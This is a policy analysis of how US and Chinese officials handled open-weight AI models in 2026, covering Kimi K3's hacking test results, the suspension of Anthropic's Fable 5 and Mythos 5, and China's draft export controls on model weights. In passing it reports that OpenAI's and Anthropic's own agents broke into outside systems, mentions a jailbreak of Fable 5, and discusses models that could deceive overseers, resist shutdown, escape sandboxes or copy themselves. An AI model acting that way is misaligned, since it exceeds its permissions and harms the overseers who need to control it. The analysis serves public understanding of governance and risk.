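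The building is therefore weak evidence against the stated concern, though it probably increases the risk somewhat by allowing larger training runs sooner. Removing the testing term is stronger evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a concerned government would have dropped the term without a replacement, and an 80% chance that an unconcerned one would have. If the observer was 50% confident that the government was sincere, they would now be about 27% confident. But Trump revoked Biden's whole order at once. If that doubles the chance that a concerned government would have dropped the term, to 60%, the observer would be about 43% confident.

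Keeping the term would have required little sacrifice. It applied only to companies that wanted federal land, and the government was offering them something valuable in return. Those companies would have borne most of the burden, in staff time and possible delays. The administration later accepted a much more expensive condition for the sake of household electricity bills.

The federal government can still change course, for instance by adding testing requirements to future leases, loans and grants. But the December law limits its ability to withdraw final permits, according to policy analysts cited by ABC News. This protects investors from a change of president, but it could also hinder a president who became alarmed about AI. Congress could pass a new law, and The Standard reports that Democrats plan a range of bills on AI and data centres when they take control of both chambers in 2027.

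## American policy on open weights and on foreign access to closed models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, whose weights the company keeps private. Less than two months later, the White House told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new testing programme. A government mainly worried about losing control of AI would more likely have been stricter with open-weight models, because a test before release is the last chance to stop them, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model at any time.

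### From monitoring to encouragement

Biden's 2023 executive order asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. NTIA judged releases by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and to restrict access to weights if the evidence justified doing so.

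Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Officials who rely on monitoring therefore need to test open models before release, or learn about their dangers from closed models, which usually reach a given capability first.

Trump's AI Action Plan went further in July 2025 and encouraged open weights. It argued that start-ups could build on open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies with sensitive data could run them on their own machines, and that academics needed them for research. It also called for American models, reflecting American values, to become the world's standard. The plan left each release decision to the developer and proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. Some research on open models could help people keep control of AI, but the plan did not give this as a reason for openness.

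### The reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Some American officials responded with threats. Thorbecke reports in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts American dealings with the companies on it, was also under consideration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The administration also accused the company of copying Anthropic's technology through "distillation", training one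 model on the outputs of another.

Officials had considered similar measures before. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a source told Axios (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). A committee of several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions, according to The Next Web (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Officials also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

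The new threats alarmed American companies that build on Chinese models. In a letter quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*, 179 start-ups warned that a ban would act as "a tax on intelligence". Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted a separate letter defending both open models and distillation, which Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic signed neither letter. David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy chief, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". The administration then shifted its focus from restrictions to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

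Officials' public complaints were about theft and competition. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights while accusing Chinese companies of stealing. That position allows action against Moonshot but does not address what happens if any developer, Chinese or American, publishes a model that nobody can reliably control.

### The exemption from testing

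Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August the White House told companies that the programme would leave out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

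In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, says the programme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models because it relies on developers' cooperation. But American developers of open models could have volunteered too. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exemption applies "at least for now" and that officials want both open and closed models to succeed.

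Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its completion. That argument is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but it doesn't justify exempting open models from a flexible, voluntary test. The administration's support for open models also had limits, as the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies for national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

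Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which would also burden his company's cheaper rivals. Just Security proposed that the government allow models onto the American market only after they passed tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would keep a model that failed out of many American products, but could not stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

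### What the government found in Kimi K3

American officials could still test Chinese models without the developers' help. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities while its weights were still private, and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

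The first test, ExploitBench, consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it completes, from reaching the faulty code to taking over the target and running any code on it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to the network and ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

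| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 vulnerabilities used to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The evaluators turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

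The gap was large, but one success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route for the attack.

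The evaluators measured what Kimi K3 could do when directed to attack. They did not report whether it would attack without instructions, deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. The results are therefore mainly evidence about misuse, though the ability to break into networks would also help an AI system trying to escape human control.

This was the kind of monitoring NTIA had recommended, and it took place before the weights were public. The evaluators could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release. Moonshot then released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

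### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

A month before Kimi K3 appeared, the US government showed that it could remove a closed model from use very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

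On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

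Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

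Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but four members of Congress from both parties also asked, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability.

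#### The legal basis

The order combined two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lutnick applied the second power to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

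He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival that collects enough answers can distil the model. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules already exclude compiled programs from the relevant controls even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct their source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

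#### Why access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Lutnick gave a broader explanation in the letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. The government had therefore gained influence over later models as well as getting this one fixed.

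### Misuse, rivalry or loss of control

The suspension was mainly a response to fear of misuse, especially by rival states. Someone triggered it by getting a model to do something its developer had forbidden, and the main fix was a better filter. Lutnick's order distinguished between users by nationality, which would make little sense as a defence against a model acting on its own. Anthropic could have kept running both models with American staff, but a model that deceived its overseers would have been just as dangerous under American supervision.

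Politics may also have played a part. According to Reuters, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied.

The order placed a heavy burden on Anthropic and its customers and went against the administration's wish to spread American AI around the world, so it is fairly strong evidence that officials took hacking seriously. But a government that feared foreign hackers could have issued the same order without ever considering loss of control. That summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models were much closer to loss of control than the jailbreak had been. After the companies disclosed them, officials sped up a programme that remained voluntary.

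Officials could defend treating open and closed models differently. The best closed models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, and an American ban on open weights would not have removed Chinese ones from the internet. Officials could therefore argue that encouraging American open models adds little danger and gives the United States more influence over which models people use. How openness affects loss of control is also uncertain.

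That defence supports a rule based on what models can do, but the testing programme exempts open-weight models however capable they are. CNN reports that experts believe open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an open model may soon match the one that Lutnick had Anthropic switch off. The government could easily have included open models in voluntary tests, and leaving them out is modest evidence that losing control of AI was not its main concern. Although the government can end the exemption at any time, it cannot recall open models published before then.

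## Chinese support for open-weight releases

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, ten days after Xi Jinping called for better measures against losing control of AI. Officials in Beijing could have stopped the release but did not. Xi had also encouraged open source in that speech, so the release did not go against him. Whether China's support for open weights contradicts his warning depends on how much the government does beyond what companies would do anyway, and on how much published weights add to the risk of losing control.

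### What the government does

The Chinese government supported open source before today's language models existed. The officials who wrote its 2017 AI plan saw open-source collaboration as a way to pool the strengths of universities, companies and government, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Webster notes that Google researchers had published the paper behind modern language models only days before the plan, so the officials can't have had such models in mind.

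In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan encouraged universities and research institutes to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess academic work. In Shanghai, Xi mentioned the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, as an opportunity for other countries, but did not connect it with open source.

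The Chinese government has spent little directly on open models. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it has mostly supported their developers indirectly, through engineering education, research funding and computing infrastructure, which also help companies that keep their models closed. Some local governments offer money to organisations that work with open-source communities, and state bodies have invested in Z.AI (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

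Abroad, Chinese diplomats present open models as a gift to poorer countries. They promoted open-source AI in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a July 2025 action plan. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*, Xi treats China's open models as a global public good.

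China also expects to benefit when other countries use its models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an article in which the law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt the models will also accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Trump's Action Plan expresses much the same hope for American models.

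### What companies decide for themselves

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, told an interviewer that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its leaders saw from the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access. He added that a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market, because customers there do not trust its online service.

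Other companies have kept models closed, at least for a time. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service, then went back to publishing the weights of its best models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks the earlier decision was commercial, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and can serve customers itself.

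The government evidently does not make companies publish their best models, since ByteDance keeps its own closed. Moonshot could have done the same with Kimi K3. Beijing therefore contributes to any particular release mainly by permitting it, along with giving public approval that makes publishing feel safe for a company.

### The models of 2026

Webster lists DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as releases that Beijing allowed. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks, according to *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026). Users also praised it as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday programming.

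Kimi K3 followed on 16 July with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released a year earlier. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for building web pages and apps, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). On several broader benchmarks, independent evaluators ranked it third among model families, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026).

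How far these models trail the best American ones depends on the measure. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability in real work. K3 was far behind the best American models in the American and British hacking tests. Webster puts the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind, which he describes as the consensus in Silicon Valley. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He had a reason to stress the gap, since an investor might well give more money to a company that is short of chips.

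### Why Beijing might accept the risk

Webster reasons that the Chinese government can stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so officials must not have considered these three releases unacceptably risky.

This assumes that officials considered the risk before the weights came out. In K3's case they probably did. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Moonshot then announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights, which gave officials time to intervene. But an undecided government will also let releases continue, which weakens the inference. The inference also concerns only each model's marginal risk, not how much officials fear losing control of AI in general.

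According to Webster, open releases showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than many people had thought, and put Chinese technology into products around the world. Foreign companies that build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Start-ups that release open models attract investors and staff. Cheap open models also undercut the American companies that charge high prices for closed ones.

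Cheung and Wang add two benefits that concern China's own security. Makers of Chinese chips can adapt their hardware and software to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, with no supplier able to cut them off. This second benefit is a weaker reason for publishing weights than it seems, because a ministry could obtain them from a developer such as Moonshot under a private agreement and run the model on its own machines.

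Webster doubts that worries about political dissent would make officials change their minds, although people often suggest they would. The state checks the identity of internet users and watches the platforms that reach large audiences, and Chinese developers train some political discipline into the weights.

Webster takes cyberattacks more seriously. A strong open model could help criminals or foreign governments attack Chinese systems, and China's reputation would suffer if a Chinese model caused a disaster elsewhere. But China was already vulnerable to skilled attackers, and a model is only part of what an attacker needs. When Anthropic found serious vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos, it also had expert staff and a great deal of computing power. Webster expects Beijing to act if it sees attackers who lack only a good enough model.

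A biological or chemical weapon designed with AI, even if only as a laboratory demonstration, could also alarm China's leaders. They might respond with measures short of banning open release, such as requiring developers to remove dangerous information from the training data.

Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably be the first to face any extraordinary danger, including loss of control, which would give China time to see what happened and block its own releases.

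Events that summer partly tested this idea. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems when Moonshot published K3's weights on the site, and Chinese officials still let the release go ahead. They could reasonably have thought that K3 wasn't good enough at hacking to do the same. But waiting for American accidents works only if the danger comes from capabilities that American models reach first. If a flaw in Moonshot's own training made K3 tend to deceive its users, an accident involving an American model would not reveal it.

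### The safety framework and open models

Chinese experts had discussed the dangers of open weights well before these releases. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these dangers is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025.

It identifies two risks. A defect in a published model can spread to the products that other developers build on it, and criminals can use open models to train "malicious models" more easily. The only countermeasure it proposes is to do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The document does not specify who should make the assessment or what should happen if a model fails it.

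The framework is more specific about preventing loss of control. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also mentions a way to return to an earlier version of a model. A company that hosts its own model can put all of these safeguards in place. Once it has published the weights, it can't apply them to other people's copies, and each operator would have to build its own. The framework nevertheless does not advise against open release.

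The framework is voluntary, so none of this is legally binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become binding standards. The framework grades AI risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after the framework was published, the standards committee invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard. China's binding rules apply mainly to AI services offered to the public in China, particularly to their political content. Companies including Alibaba, which publishes its own models, took part in drafting the framework, which may partly explain why its advice on such models is so mild.

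### Does open release contradict fear of losing control?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open models, describes the two properties behind the charge of contradiction: nobody can recall the weights, and users can get around the safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which people have removed every safeguard. Developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen there, so the company could not withdraw it.

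Removing a model's refusals mainly helps people misuse it. Publishing the weights also leaves supervision to whoever runs a copy, which is more closely linked to loss of control. The host of a closed model can watch what the model does, limit what it connects to and shut it down.

If a hospital runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, the model is under human control, but the humans are the hospital's staff. That satisfies Xi's demand for human control as long as the staff are competent. The difficulty is the number of operators. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a dangerous model run beyond recall, and that these chances are independent. Then:

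**chance that at least one of 10,000 operators fails = 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%**

The figures are illustrative, and the calculation applies only to a model that would try to escape and could succeed. Nobody has published evidence that K3 is such a model. Customers of a closed model can be careless too, but its host can cut off everyone's access.

#### "The models are behind the frontier"

Closed American models will usually have dangerous capabilities before open Chinese models do, so the Chinese models add less risk. This is the best defence of the summer 2026 releases, but it gets weaker as Chinese models catch up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. If Chinese open models are six months behind, one of similar ability would arrive around October. Mark Witzke of the University of California San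 Diego told Shen that China might then find such models too dangerous to release, as the United States had.

American measures against distillation may not preserve American models' lead over Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says distillation alone is unlikely to explain how close the Chinese model K3 came to the best American models, and points to the talent and resources that China is putting into AI.

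#### "Few people can run them"

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country with enough of it, the United States, already has better ones. The engineer's company publishes its models, but the point about hardware is easy to check. If each of K3's parameters takes up one byte, the weights need 2.8 trillion bytes of memory. An H200 has about 141 billion, so:

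**chips needed to hold the model = 2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20**

Twenty of these chips would cost $500,000 at $25,000 each, and serving many users would take far more of them. Renting 20 at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $60 an hour, which a small company or a criminal group could afford. Developers can also distil a large model into smaller, less capable ones. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Hardware costs therefore limit how many copies people run more than who can run one.

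#### "Outsiders can inspect them"

Published weights let researchers look for hidden flaws, and what they find can make later models easier to control. The findings help much less with the model being studied, because researchers start work after its release and cannot repair the copies already in use. Some testing does not require publication, as the American and British tests of K3 showed. A government that wanted the benefits of inspection could give researchers access before allowing publication.

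#### "Wide access helps defenders"

Anthropic first gave Mythos to trusted organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Most of the world's hospitals, banks and ministries were not among them, and an open model gives them a similar, if weaker, tool. Better-defended networks would also be harder for a runaway AI system to enter. But attackers get the open model on the same day, and many organisations are slow to repair known faults. This reply is mostly about misuse and bears indirectly on loss of control.

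Together, the replies make it reasonable to fear losing control of AI and still allow a model like K3. They would not justify promising to allow every future model, and Chinese officials do not appear to have promised that.

### How firmly Xi committed himself

Xi's single line on open source in Shanghai is the closest thing to such a promise, and specialists disagree about how much it meant. The AI newsletter Interconnects took it as a firm decision, writing in *Kimi K3* that Xi "very directly committed" the future of Chinese AI to open source.

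Sheehan thinks Xi only restated existing policy, since the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative has a very similar line. He had expected Xi to endorse openness more strongly if the leadership were fully committed to it, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was addressed to other countries.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, concluded that China was not ready to abandon open source, partly because its popularity offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Webster thinks officials want both openness and security but have not decided how to balance them.

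The views of Sheehan, Schaefer and Webster are closer to each other than to that of Interconnects, and the debate inside China supports them. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would normally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public through a commentary account it runs. The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls followed in October.

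Huang's examples are all forms of misuse, so they do not clearly cover a model that resisted shutdown but contained no information about weapons or hacking.

### The policy as it stood in summer 2026

Chinese leaders argued that openness would promote innovation, technological independence and fairness to poorer countries. They did not claim that it would help people keep control of AI, so nobody can test the policy against such a claim. The policy probably raised the risk of losing control slightly, by spreading capable models to operators whom no one supervises. The size of the increase is very uncertain, and it may have been close to zero for models that trailed the frontier.

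A government with no fear of losing control of AI would almost certainly have allowed the same releases. Suppose an observer puts that probability at 0.95, and thinks a worried government would have allowed K3 with probability 0.6, given its distance from the best American models. Allowing the release would then lower the observer's belief that Beijing's concern is sincere from 50% to about 39%. As the gap closes, a worried government becomes less likely to allow the next release. If the 0.6 fell to 0.2, allowing a release would lower the belief from 50% to about 17%. Each new release could therefore count more heavily against what Xi had said, even if Beijing's policy did not change.

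The Chinese government gave up almost nothing by allowing open-weight releases. Under a ban, start-ups would have lost foreign users and investors, and Xi would have had to withdraw the offer at the centre of his appeal to developing countries. Much of the risk from the releases fell on people in other countries, who had no say in the decision. Because the government gave up so little, the releases are poor evidence of what officials believed about the risk.

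Officials could change the policy for future models at any time, which makes their tolerance of open-weight releases easier to reconcile with a sincere fear of what later models might do. A change would not undo the release of K3, whose weights are already public.

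## China's draft export controls on model weights, October 2026

When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials in Beijing were already discussing whether to limit foreigners' access to China's best models. In October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring developers to obtain an export licence before sending the weights of their most advanced models abroad. Of all China's policies on advanced AI, this is the one that could most plausibly be called restraint, and MOFCOM said it would help keep AI under human control. But publishing weights for everyone is the only kind of export that nobody can reverse, and the ministry promised automatic licences to companies that do it.

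### The meetings before the draft

In the month or so before 8 July, MOFCOM led meetings with technology companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. Participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed, including some unreleased ones. One source said officials also talked about treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

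Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, because it could exploit software vulnerabilities and Washington might use it against China. That worry doesn't explain the proposed limits very well, since keeping Qwen in China would not protect the country from Mythos. The limits fit better with other steps Beijing took that year to keep technology in the country. In April, the state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

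### What the draft covers

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

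The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They also cover models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive legal category), high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, and some deepfake detection systems. The China analyst Alex Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the entry on malicious code extends to AI that is good at escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) and copying itself. This entry is the closest the draft comes to addressing loss of control directly, because a system would need abilities like these to escape human control.

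The 17 restrictions range from chip design and computing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips to translation software for China's minority languages. The most important one covers the "core technology" of large models, which includes a model's weights, checkpoints saved during training, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training the model and running it more efficiently.

### How the thresholds combine

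A model's core technology falls under this restriction if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. One applies if the important data is legally available to the public. The other applies if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, for example that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Neither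 exception helps a model that meets one of the three tests above. In short:

**licence needed = (10^26 FLOP, or 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten rank) or (important data without an exception)**

Press accounts combined these conditions in different ways. A Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), described the restriction as covering models trained on important data that also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. An Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, treated size and world-leading ability as alternatives and did not add the data condition. Both law firms list important data separately, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which goes through the draft entry by entry, also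 treats the three tests as alternatives. Their reading is probably right, because under Bloomberg's a developer could freely export a model of any size that was not trained on important data.

The computing threshold does not yet affect any Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The size threshold is the one that matters now, because Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of themselves for each token. One of Alibaba's models, for example, is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

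**tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion**

If the model used all its parameters on every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit based on computing power alone would therefore not cover most of China's largest models.

### Three models under the tests

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the size threshold. But Moonshot published the weights in July, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot would need a licence only to export what it has not published, such as the training code. It would also need a licence before releasing a successor of the same size.

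**Qwen3.8-Max**, from Alibaba, also has more than 2 trillion parameters. Any weights Alibaba has already published are exempt. Alibaba would need a licence to give an unpublished version to an American cloud company to run, but it could serve American customers from its own computers in China without one.

**DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** is a harder case. ChinaTalk notes that none of DeepSeek's models has more than 2 trillion parameters, and V4.1-Flash must be well below the computing threshold too. But Colville found it ranked as the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The draft does not specify whose rankings count. If MOFCOM accepts OpenRouter's, popularity alone would bring a fairly small model under the controls.

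The same uncertainty affects software. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run more cheaply. Colville thinks it could count as controlled technology because it supports a top-ranked model. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush releases before the rule becomes final. The draft could therefore lead companies to publish more weights in the short term.

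The ranking test also includes safety, so a model could need a licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world. This is odd if the purpose is to keep AI under control, but it makes sense if officials see good safety methods as valuable technology that competitors should not get for free. The rule could also slow the spread of methods that help people elsewhere control AI.

### What stays exempt, and what gets an automatic licence

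MOFCOM explained the exemptions in a set of questions and answers, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The exemptions depend on whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
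| The developer runs it in China and offers it through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence |
| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| The developer copies it to its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone | Automatic licence |
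| The weights are already public | No licence |

Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. MOFCOM promised further help for exports to other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. As Akin explains, automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. A model that fell under one of the bans could not get one, even if its developer wanted to publish it.

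The ministry used the phrase *ji bao ji chu* for automatic licensing, which means roughly that a company can export as soon as it reports. It is not yet clear how this would work, because China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, according to Colville. He expects open releases to continue, with officials more interested in monitoring them than in stopping them.

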